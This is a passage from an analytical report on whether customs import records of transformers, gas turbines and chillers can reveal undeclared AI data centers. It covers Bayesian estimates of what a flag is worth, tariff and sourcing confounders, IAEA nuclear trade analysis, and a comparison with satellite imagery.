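Port figures can narrow the search, but the port of entry may be far from the site. USTradeNumbers' *Imports* lists Chicago O'Hare airport as the leading entry point for miscellaneous electrical machinery, ahead of the land crossing at Laredo, Texas. A 380 MW turbine for Memphis would probably arrive by ship on the Gulf coast and continue by river. An analyst who saw the unusual entry in New Orleans or Houston could reasonably assume that the turbine was for a power station in Texas or Louisiana.

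Only shipping records can connect an import to a company. A bill of lading is the document in which a carrier lists the sender, the receiver, the cargo and its weight. US customs releases much of this information for goods that arrive by sea, and firms such as Panjiva and ImportGenius sell searchable copies. The records can be available within days or weeks of a ship's arrival.

These records leave out goods that arrive by truck or rail, which matters because Mexico is a major supplier. México, ¿Cómo Vamos?'s *AI infrastructure is a North American economic security issue* (2026), which draws on Waugh's data, puts Mexico's share of trade in AI-related cooling equipment at 34.6%. The Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026) puts its share of US transformer imports at 34% by value. The records may also omit an importer's name, because importers can ask customs to withhold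 it.

Even when a name is public, it may not be the one the analyst is looking for. A company called CTC Properties bought the land for Colossus 2, and the turbines might be addressed to another affiliate, a contractor, or Doosan's own service company in Houston. Searching for shipments from Doosan that weigh hundreds of tonnes would be safer, but only an analyst who already suspected Doosan would think of it.

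Searching by HS code is not fully reliable because ImportGenius uses a machine learning model to predict the code for each shipment. It shows a full code only when the model is at least 80% confident, and otherwise gives just the first four or two digits. A search for 8504.23 could therefore miss a large transformer with a vague description, because the database might list it only under 8504 or 85.

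| Purchase | Did it cross a national border? | Import figures by country or port | Ship manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbines rented for Colossus 1 | Probably not for this site | None | None |
| Power plant bought overseas (reported July 2025) | Reported, but arrival not confirmed | About five weeks after the month of arrival | Soon after arrival |
| First two Doosan turbines | Yes, due by the end of 2026 | Early February 2027, for a December arrival | Soon after arrival, perhaps without xAI's name |
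| Transformers refurbished for Abilene | No | None | None |

A rule that checked every country, port and ten-digit code separately would find more sites like these but also raise far more false flags. Ten codes, 20 supplier countries and 40 customs districts give 8,000 series. Even with a false-flag rate of 0.14% per check, the rule would raise about 11 false flags a month.

### Stockpiling before tariffs

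In the first quarter of 2025, imports of S&P Global's basket of data center goods were 79.6% higher than a year earlier. March imports were 33% higher than February's. S&P Global attributes the surge to companies buying ahead of new tariffs. A detection rule run that spring would have shown a record signal, partly because buyers took delivery earlier than they otherwise would have.

The table gives S&P Global's figures for the goods in the basket. The last column is calculated from the other two.

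| Goods | Share of basket, first quarter of 2025 | Change from a year earlier | Share of the basket's increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 67.5% | +111.1% | 80% |
| Networking equipment | 27.4% | +39.4% | 17% |
| Computer power supplies | 2.2% | +18.9% | 0.8% |
| Coolers | 1.4% | +29.9% | 0.7% |
| Transformers | 0.7% | +88.6% | 0.7% |
| Racks | 0.5% | +19.4% | 0.2% |

Servers and networking equipment therefore account for almost all of the 79.6% increase. Transformer imports grew faster than the basket as a whole but contributed less than 1% of the increase, and a fall in them would have been just as hard to see in the total.

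Stockpiling probably explains less of the rise in large transformers than of the rise in servers. A company can buy extra servers within weeks or months if the supplier has them. The buyer of a large transformer that landed in early 2025 must usually have ordered it in 2022 or 2023, long before anyone could plan around the new tariffs. That buyer could only hurry the shipment of a finished unit. Smaller transformers have shorter waits, and S&P Global does not separate transformers by size, so some of the 88.6% may still come from stockpiling.

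The later figures also suggest that demand for servers was real. de Soyres and colleagues found that worldwide imports of servers, graphics cards and their parts surged in the first quarter of 2025, partly because of early buying, and then stayed near that level through July. If companies had only been stocking up, imports should have fallen as they used up what they had bought.

A detection rule could reduce the problem by averaging data from the months before and after a tariff takes effect, but this would delay detection. An average over the first half of 2025 would not have been available until August of that year.

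### The 2026 restrictions on power equipment

On 26 August 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14420, which lets the government block the purchase, import and installation of foreign power equipment it considers a security risk. The order covers transformers, battery storage, inverters and backup power supplies. Kizhakedath reports Wood Mackenzie's estimate that the restrictions could affect more than $22 billion of equipment imported since the start of 2025, almost all of it from China.

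Transformers probably make up a small part of that $22 billion. The United States imported only $3.6 billion from China under all of heading 8504 in 2025, compared with roughly $12 billion of Chinese lithium-ion batteries. But the dollar figures understate the exposure of transformers for large data centers, because developers have been turning to Chinese suppliers for units of 100 MVA and above.

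It is unclear how many of these Chinese units go to data centers. The Coalition, citing Wood Mackenzie, reports that US utilities imported more than 8,000 high-power transformers from China in the first ten months of 2025, up from fewer than 1,500 in all of 2022. Even if all $3.6 billion went to those units, they would have cost at most $450,000 each on average, enough for about 15 MVA at the working price. A large campus would normally use units several times that size, so most of the 8,000 were probably for other buyers.

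The restrictions could distort a detection rule in either direction. Imports may rise if buyers rush to take delivery before the government issues specific bans, and fall afterwards even if construction continues. Wood Mackenzie already estimated a 15% shortage of power transformers for 2026, so some developers may delay their sites, and others may buy refurbished or American equipment that leaves no import record.

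Goods may also reach the United States through other countries. Chinese exports to Vietnam under the transformer heading grew by $1.5 billion between 2020 and 2025, while US imports from Vietnam under the same heading grew by $1.4 billion. The Coalition treats the similar increases as a sign that Chinese goods are passing through Vietnam to avoid tariffs. This evidence is suggestive, but the heading covers many kinds of goods, and the Coalition campaigns for American manufacturers. If the Coalition is right, an analyst watching for unusual imports from one supplier could mistake rerouted goods for new demand.

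### Equipment made at home

Two American data centers that look identical in satellite images can leave different traces in import figures, depending on whose equipment their builders buy. A 1 GW site that generates all its own power needs $520 million to $780 million of gas turbines. If the builder buys them from Doosan, the full amount appears in the import figures. If the builder buys them from GE Vernova's American factories, the figures include only any foreign parts those factories use, such as castings or bearings.

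US chiller imports may also fall while more data centers are being built, because manufacturers are adding domestic plants, just as TBEA's planned factory could reduce Saudi Arabia's transformer imports. Trane and Carrier are American companies that already have US factories. According to ISM's *The HVAC Industry Weathers Tariffs and Other Changes* (2026), Mitsubishi Electric plans a new US company to make data center cooling equipment in Mason, Ohio. Carrier has promised to invest $1 billion in domestic production over five years and expects a new US plant to begin making chillers and components in early 2027.

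Production in Mexico also makes import figures harder to interpret. ISM describes Mexico as an important destination for growth in heating and cooling manufacturing over the past five years. Waugh believes that some AI-related goods cross the southern border several times during production, and about a third of US exports of these goods go to Mexico. American parts could therefore leave the country, return inside a finished chiller, and count as imports at their full value. As a result, import figures can overstate how much foreign equipment a data center uses. They also miss most of the equipment at a site with American turbines.

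Servers appear much more fully in trade records because the United States still imports more than 95% of them, according to the Coalition. That is the main reason the national boom was so easy to see. An analyst can't use these records to find a site, because thousands of companies buy servers and the shipments look much alike whether they are going to Memphis, Abilene or an ordinary office.

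## What a result on announced sites says about undeclared ones

A backtest on known builds gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Someone looking for undeclared data centers also needs the probability that a flagged country has one, which depends on both rates and on how common undeclared data centers are.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose that 2% of countries host an undeclared AI data center, and that the rule flags 60% of those countries and 10% of the rest. All three figures are assumptions. The 60% is generous, since the rule has not yet produced a clear measured hit before energization in any of the four test countries.

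Among 150 countries, three would have an undeclared site and 147 would not. On average the rule flags 1.8 of the three and 14.7 of the 147, or about 2 true flags and 15 false ones. The chance that a given flag is true is 1.8 ÷ 16.5, or 11%. In general:

P(site | flag) = b × h ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of countries with an undeclared site, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. By the same reasoning, the probability that a country without a flag has an undeclared site falls from 2% to 0.9%, so the lack of a flag does little to rule one out.

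The table changes the inputs one at a time.

| Change | Probability after a flag |
|---|---|
| None (b = 2%, h = 60%, f = 10%) | 11% |
| Hit rate rises to 100% | 17% |
| Hit rate falls to 30% | 6% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 5% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 1% | 55% |
| Share of countries with a site rises to 4% | 20% |
| Search covers only 20 countries, including all three with a site (b = 15%) | 51% |

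The false-alarm rate is the most valuable input to improve. Cutting it from 10% to 1% would multiply the odds by ten, while raising the hit rate to 100% would multiply them by only 1.7. Analysts can also measure the false-alarm rate better than the other two inputs, because there are many placebo countries.

The test would need many placebo country-years, though. With a 60% hit rate, a flag is as likely to be right as wrong only when the false-alarm rate is about 1.2%. An analyst would need roughly 245 country-years without a false flag to be 95% confident that the rate is that low. All 150 countries over two years would supply enough, but Ukraine's transformer imports in 2024 and 2025 would have raised at least one false flag. In the earlier example, with four hits out of four and five false flags in only 20 placebo country-years, the probability that a flag is right could be anywhere from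 1.6% to 19%.

The share of countries with an undeclared site matters about as much, and nobody can measure it. An analyst can narrow the search with other evidence, such as records of chip sales. If that evidence correctly confines the three sites to 20 countries, the same rule produces 1.8 true flags and 1.7 false ones. The import figures are therefore far more useful late in an investigation than at the start. But this approach risks missing a site outside the 20 countries altogether.

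### Adding a second signal

Suppose that an analyst also runs a rule on chiller imports, with the same 60% detection rate and 10% false-positive rate, and that the two rules err independently. A country flagged by both has a 42% chance of hosting an undeclared site. Out of 150 countries, both rules would flag, on average, 1.1 that host a site and 1.5 that don't. Requiring both flags would catch only 36% of the sites, so the analyst should probably use the chiller flag to rank the countries flagged by the transformer rule, not to discard those without it.

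This result depends mostly on the assumption that false flags are independent, but a fast-growing city buys transformers and chillers at the same time. If half the countries with a false transformer flag also had a false chiller flag, a country with both would have a 13% chance of hosting a site, barely more than with the transformer flag alone.

The transformer rule would be better paired with a signal whose false alarms have different causes. Server imports are one candidate, although re-exports and local assembly make them hard to interpret, as in Malaysia. A satellite image of a building surrounded by cooling units and backup generators would be better still, since a growing city can import more of both goods without looking like a data center.

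### Does the score carry over?

The false-alarm rate should be almost the same for undeclared sites as for announced ones, because it applies to countries that have no large AI data center, announced or undeclared. The hit rate is probably lower for undeclared sites.

Builders of announced sites have no reason to hide, so they buy from whichever supplier can deliver soonest and describe the goods truthfully to customs. A builder who wants to avoid attention may accept a higher price or a longer wait for equipment that leaves no import record. Crusoe's refurbished transformers at Abilene left no such record, even though Crusoe chose them only to save time.

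People noticed the known builds by means other than trade data. Epoch AI came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio only because it was looking for Meta's Prometheus nearby. Most known builds are also larger than an undeclared site might be. An undeclared 100 MW site would add only about $6 million of transformers to imports.

The most serious problem is that some states don't need to import the equipment. Chinese state media report that China has about 60% of the world's transformer production capacity. If half of all undeclared builders got their equipment at home, the rule would flag 10% of those by chance. Its overall hit rate would fall from 60% to 35%, and a flag would raise the probability to 7% instead of 11%. If every undeclared builder bought at home, a flag would leave the probability at 2%.

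Confidentiality rules could also remove the entry an analyst most wants. Versino, Cojazzi and Contini explain in *Understanding nuclear trade* that the European Union and some other countries treat trade figures as confidential when they would reveal information such as the value of a single shipment. This is most likely to happen when a small country buys one very large transformer in a year.

All four test countries are expanding their grids or data centers quickly. An undeclared site might be easier to detect if it were in a country building little else. If a country normally imported $10 million of large transformers a year and its imports varied by the same percentage as Malaysia's, a site of about 55 MW would stand out. But $10 million buys only three or four large transformers, so one ordinary substation would stand out too.

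### The case for watching imports anyway

Even if most of this is true, there is still a good argument for the method. A large transformer is too bulky to smuggle easily and appears in the customs records of two governments, so falsifying the importer's record isn't enough to conceal it. Baker and colleagues also noted that evading one check can expose a state to another.

Few firms make the largest machines. Janssens, Cojazzi and colleagues write in *Innovation in Safeguards R&D and EU Contributions to Strengthening the Global Safeguards* that when only a few producers of a nuclear material exist, an analyst can study their business relations, the purchase enquiries they receive and the quantities they ship. This approach suits gas turbines, which have three main makers at the large end, better than transformers. But China has a large share of transformer capacity, so Chinese manufacturers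 and customs officers probably know about many of the transformers that other countries buy. Inspectors would need China's cooperation to use that knowledge.

The rule would still save inspectors many searches. If they picked countries at random, they would have to search 90 of the 150 to expect to find 1.8 of the three sites. With the rule, they would search 16 or 17. Most of those searches would find nothing, but that is acceptable if a search is cheap and an undeclared site is dangerous. Combining signals would also help. If three independent signals of this strength all flagged the same country, the probability that it had an undeclared site would be 82%.

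This argument seems a sound way to decide where to look, but it is a much weaker basis for accusing anybody, partly because three independent signals are hard to find when they all come from the same customs totals. It also assumes the 60% hit rate, which concealment and domestic production reduce.

### How nuclear inspectors use trade data

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material peacefully, has worked on a similar problem for two decades. According to an IAEA article, the agency set up a trade analysis unit in November 2004 in response to covert nuclear trade, which it previously had no specific tools to address. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has helped it find and evaluate trade data since 2007. *World Trade Data* (2010), the centre's survey of available databases, started from the hypothesis that they might indicate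 undeclared activities.

Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* describes the daily work of Malin Ardhammar, who mostly compares what a state has declared with national trade statistics, the United Nations' Comtrade database and industry websites. She checks quantities, dates, places, and the names and addresses of suppliers and recipients. IAEA analysts monitor uranium and reactor parts regularly, and look at goods such as carbon fibre and mass spectrometers case by case. When the records don't match, the agency can question the state or send inspectors.

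Customs codes are as broad for nuclear goods as they are for data center equipment, but prices can partly make up for this. Versino, Cojazzi and Contini give the example of pressure transducers, sensors that can measure uranium gas in an enrichment plant but share code 9026.20 with ordinary pressure gauges. Export-controlled models cost around $1,000, so the researchers divided each month's trade value by the number of items. They kept only the months with an average price between $800 and $1,200, which left a few entries to ask about.

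A price filter would help much less with transformers. It could separate 100 MVA units from 15 MVA ones within code 8504.23, but a data center and a grid company buy the same 100 MVA transformer at the same price.

Much of the value of the IAEA's trade analysis comes from estimating what states could do, rather than from catching violations. *The use of trade statistics to map States’ nuclear related industrial capabilities* (Versino, Marinova and colleagues, 2018) describes how to judge what equipment a state can make or buy. According to *Analyzing Information On Nuclear-Related Trade, Industrial Capabilities And Technical Assistance* (Ardhammar, Ayache and colleagues), this judgment feeds an estimate of how long the state would need to produce weapons material, which influences how often and how intensively the agency inspects. An AI agreement could use import records in the same way.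 A country's transformer purchases could set an upper limit on how much new computing it could power, even if they never revealed a site.

Nobody seems to have published a detection record for this work. Baute and Ardhammar (2018), in *Responding to verification challenges caused by increasing nuclear-related trade*, write that trade analysis has strengthened safeguards for more than a decade. They report that the trade analysis unit delivered about 90 reports in 2017 to the groups that evaluate each state, but this figure doesn't show how many discoveries resulted. Listner, of the German research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich, explains that the IAEA's methods have known detection probabilities at declared facilities, but that better numbers are scarce for undeclared ones because specialists thought calculating them was impossible and avoided it. Arno (2022), in *Performance Targets for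 IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities*, discusses targets for this kind of detection, which don't show how well it has worked in the past.

Nuclear trade analysis has no hit rate that data center analysts could use. The closest figure covers IAEA safeguards as a whole. In *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, an older essay, Roberts counts four prominent cases of illicit nuclear activity and finds that the agency detected violations in only one, North Korea. Those four cases show little about trade analysis, which was at most one of several tools in use.

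The IAEA uses trade data as one part of a wider evaluation of each state because most of the evidence is weak on its own. Janssens and colleagues distinguish goods with only nuclear uses, where one attempted purchase may justify a special inspection, from dual-use goods, which are weaker indicators. Transformers are an extreme case of dual-use goods. Janssens and colleagues also describe detecting extra production in a country that already makes the equipment as a major challenge. An analyst could instead look for imports of special materials or manufacturing machines. For transformers, that might mean the steel in their cores, but China's transformer industry uses so much of it that one data center's share would be too small to notice.

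The nuclear analysts also have two advantages that no AI agreement yet provides. They can compare trade records with a state's declaration, so an outlier is a mismatch with what the state itself said. And under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens the agency's access, states report their exports of listed nuclear equipment, including the quantity, date and intended location of use. Similar reports on large turbines and transformers would remove most of the guesswork in a national import total. Janssens and colleagues complain that states don't have to report imports as systematically, though they consider imports more relevant than exports when judging a particular country.

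### Huawei's data center at Horinger

An AI data center that Huawei is building near Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, allows a check on the claim about domestic equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), three of its buildings were running in August 2026, with an estimated 170 MW of IT power and computing capacity equal to about 81,000 H100 chips. A study by Ben Cottier, published on 6 November 2026 and listed on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, puts this computing capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2.

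Huawei announced the Horinger site, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, and crews began clearing land in October 2023 after an official ceremony. A local government notice reported that one building had passed a completion step in September 2026. But Epoch AI's researchers had to work out the site's size, largely from the cooling equipment visible in seven high-resolution satellite images. They then inferred the number of chips from Huawei's sales. Xataka reports two cross-checks, a substation of 304 MW and backup generators of 230 MW.

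Xataka overstates the case when it says that Epoch AI used no official data, only what is visible from the sky. Xataka gives the four densely cooled buildings a capacity of 286 MW, while Epoch AI's own record lists 216 MW for the same four once the last one opens. The gap almost certainly arises because Epoch AI assumes that the racks are about 76% full, the occupancy rate reported for the surrounding district. Satellite images can't verify that rate, and applying it lowers 286 MW by about a quarter, to 217 MW.

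The satellite images also helped to date the start of operations, because moving fans leave coloured smears in them and working cooling towers sometimes give off visible vapour. Epoch AI used the smears to date the start of operations in the first building to June 2025.

Import figures played no part, and could hardly have. None of these accounts names the maker of the transformers, but it is very likely Chinese. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 351 MW in early 2028, and the transformers for that would cost about $22 million at the working price. If they came from a Chinese factory, they would add nothing to imports, and the rule would miss Horinger even at ten times its size.

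The Horinger case supports the claim that researchers can use satellites to estimate the size of a data center when its owner hasn't published it. It doesn't prove that satellites can find an undeclared site, because the researchers knew which district to look at.

### Satellite images compared with import figures

In theory, images give far more warning before energization. The table compares the date disturbed land first appeared in an image with the date the site began operating. Figures for the Ajman site in the UAE come from the Federation of American Scientists, and its opening date is the builder's target.

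| Site | Ground work visible | First operation | Warning from images | Warning from import figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | February 2026 | January 2028 | 23 months | 3 months |
| Horinger | October 2023 | June 2025 | 20 months | None, if the equipment is Chinese |
| Ajman (100 MW) | May 2024 | December 2026 (planned) | 31 months | None, since its trace of $6–7 million is too small |

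The long warning times depend on somebody having watched the right site and understood what was there. At Ajman, the image from May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units near a housing development. The yards became recognizable as part of a data center project only when Khazna announced it five months later. The same hindsight can make a trade rule look better than it is.

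An analyst with no tip would have to wait for features that distinguish a data center from other buildings, chiefly the cooling equipment, and these are installed late. Horinger's first building looked structurally complete in an image from 24 February 2025 and was running by 11 June. Counting from that image gives three and a half months of warning, about the same as in the worked example for imports. The building may have been recognisable somewhat earlier, since the images are months apart.

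Images detect small sites much better than import data does. Clymer's classifier found every known facility above 10 MW, while the import rule needs a site of about 290 MW even in Malaysia. Images also work regardless of where the equipment came from. In April 2025, photographs from a commissioned flight over xAI's first Memphis site showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had been offered permits for 15. The turbines were probably already in the country, so customs data would not have shown them.

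But the Federation considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. The buildings can look generic, and smaller ones may occupy existing commercial premises. Substations in hot countries may be indoors. Epoch AI adds that Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious outdoor cooling fans. Heat-sensing satellites may fill some of these gaps. The company SatVu launched one in March 2026 that can distinguish details down to 3.5 metres, but the Federation lists its use on data centers as future work.

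Import figures are cheaper to collect than commercial images. National totals are often free, and one analyst can check 150 countries quickly. The Federation says commercial images cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At those prices, images of one known site like Horinger cost at most tens of thousands of dollars, but a single pass over a country of 100,000 square kilometres, somewhat larger than the UAE, costs at least $1.5 million.

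At that price, if all 150 countries were this size, searching the 16 or 17 flagged ones once would cost about $25 million, compared with $135 million for the 90 that a random search would need. The real saving is smaller because analysts would start with free images at 10-metre resolution. A trade flag also narrows the search only to a country, while Epoch AI's manual searches began from a city or a county.

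A site large enough to stand out in import totals is usually large enough to see from space, so the import rule adds little. The exception is a programme split over many modest sites in ordinary-looking buildings, because each site is hard to spot from space but the import total stays nearly the same.
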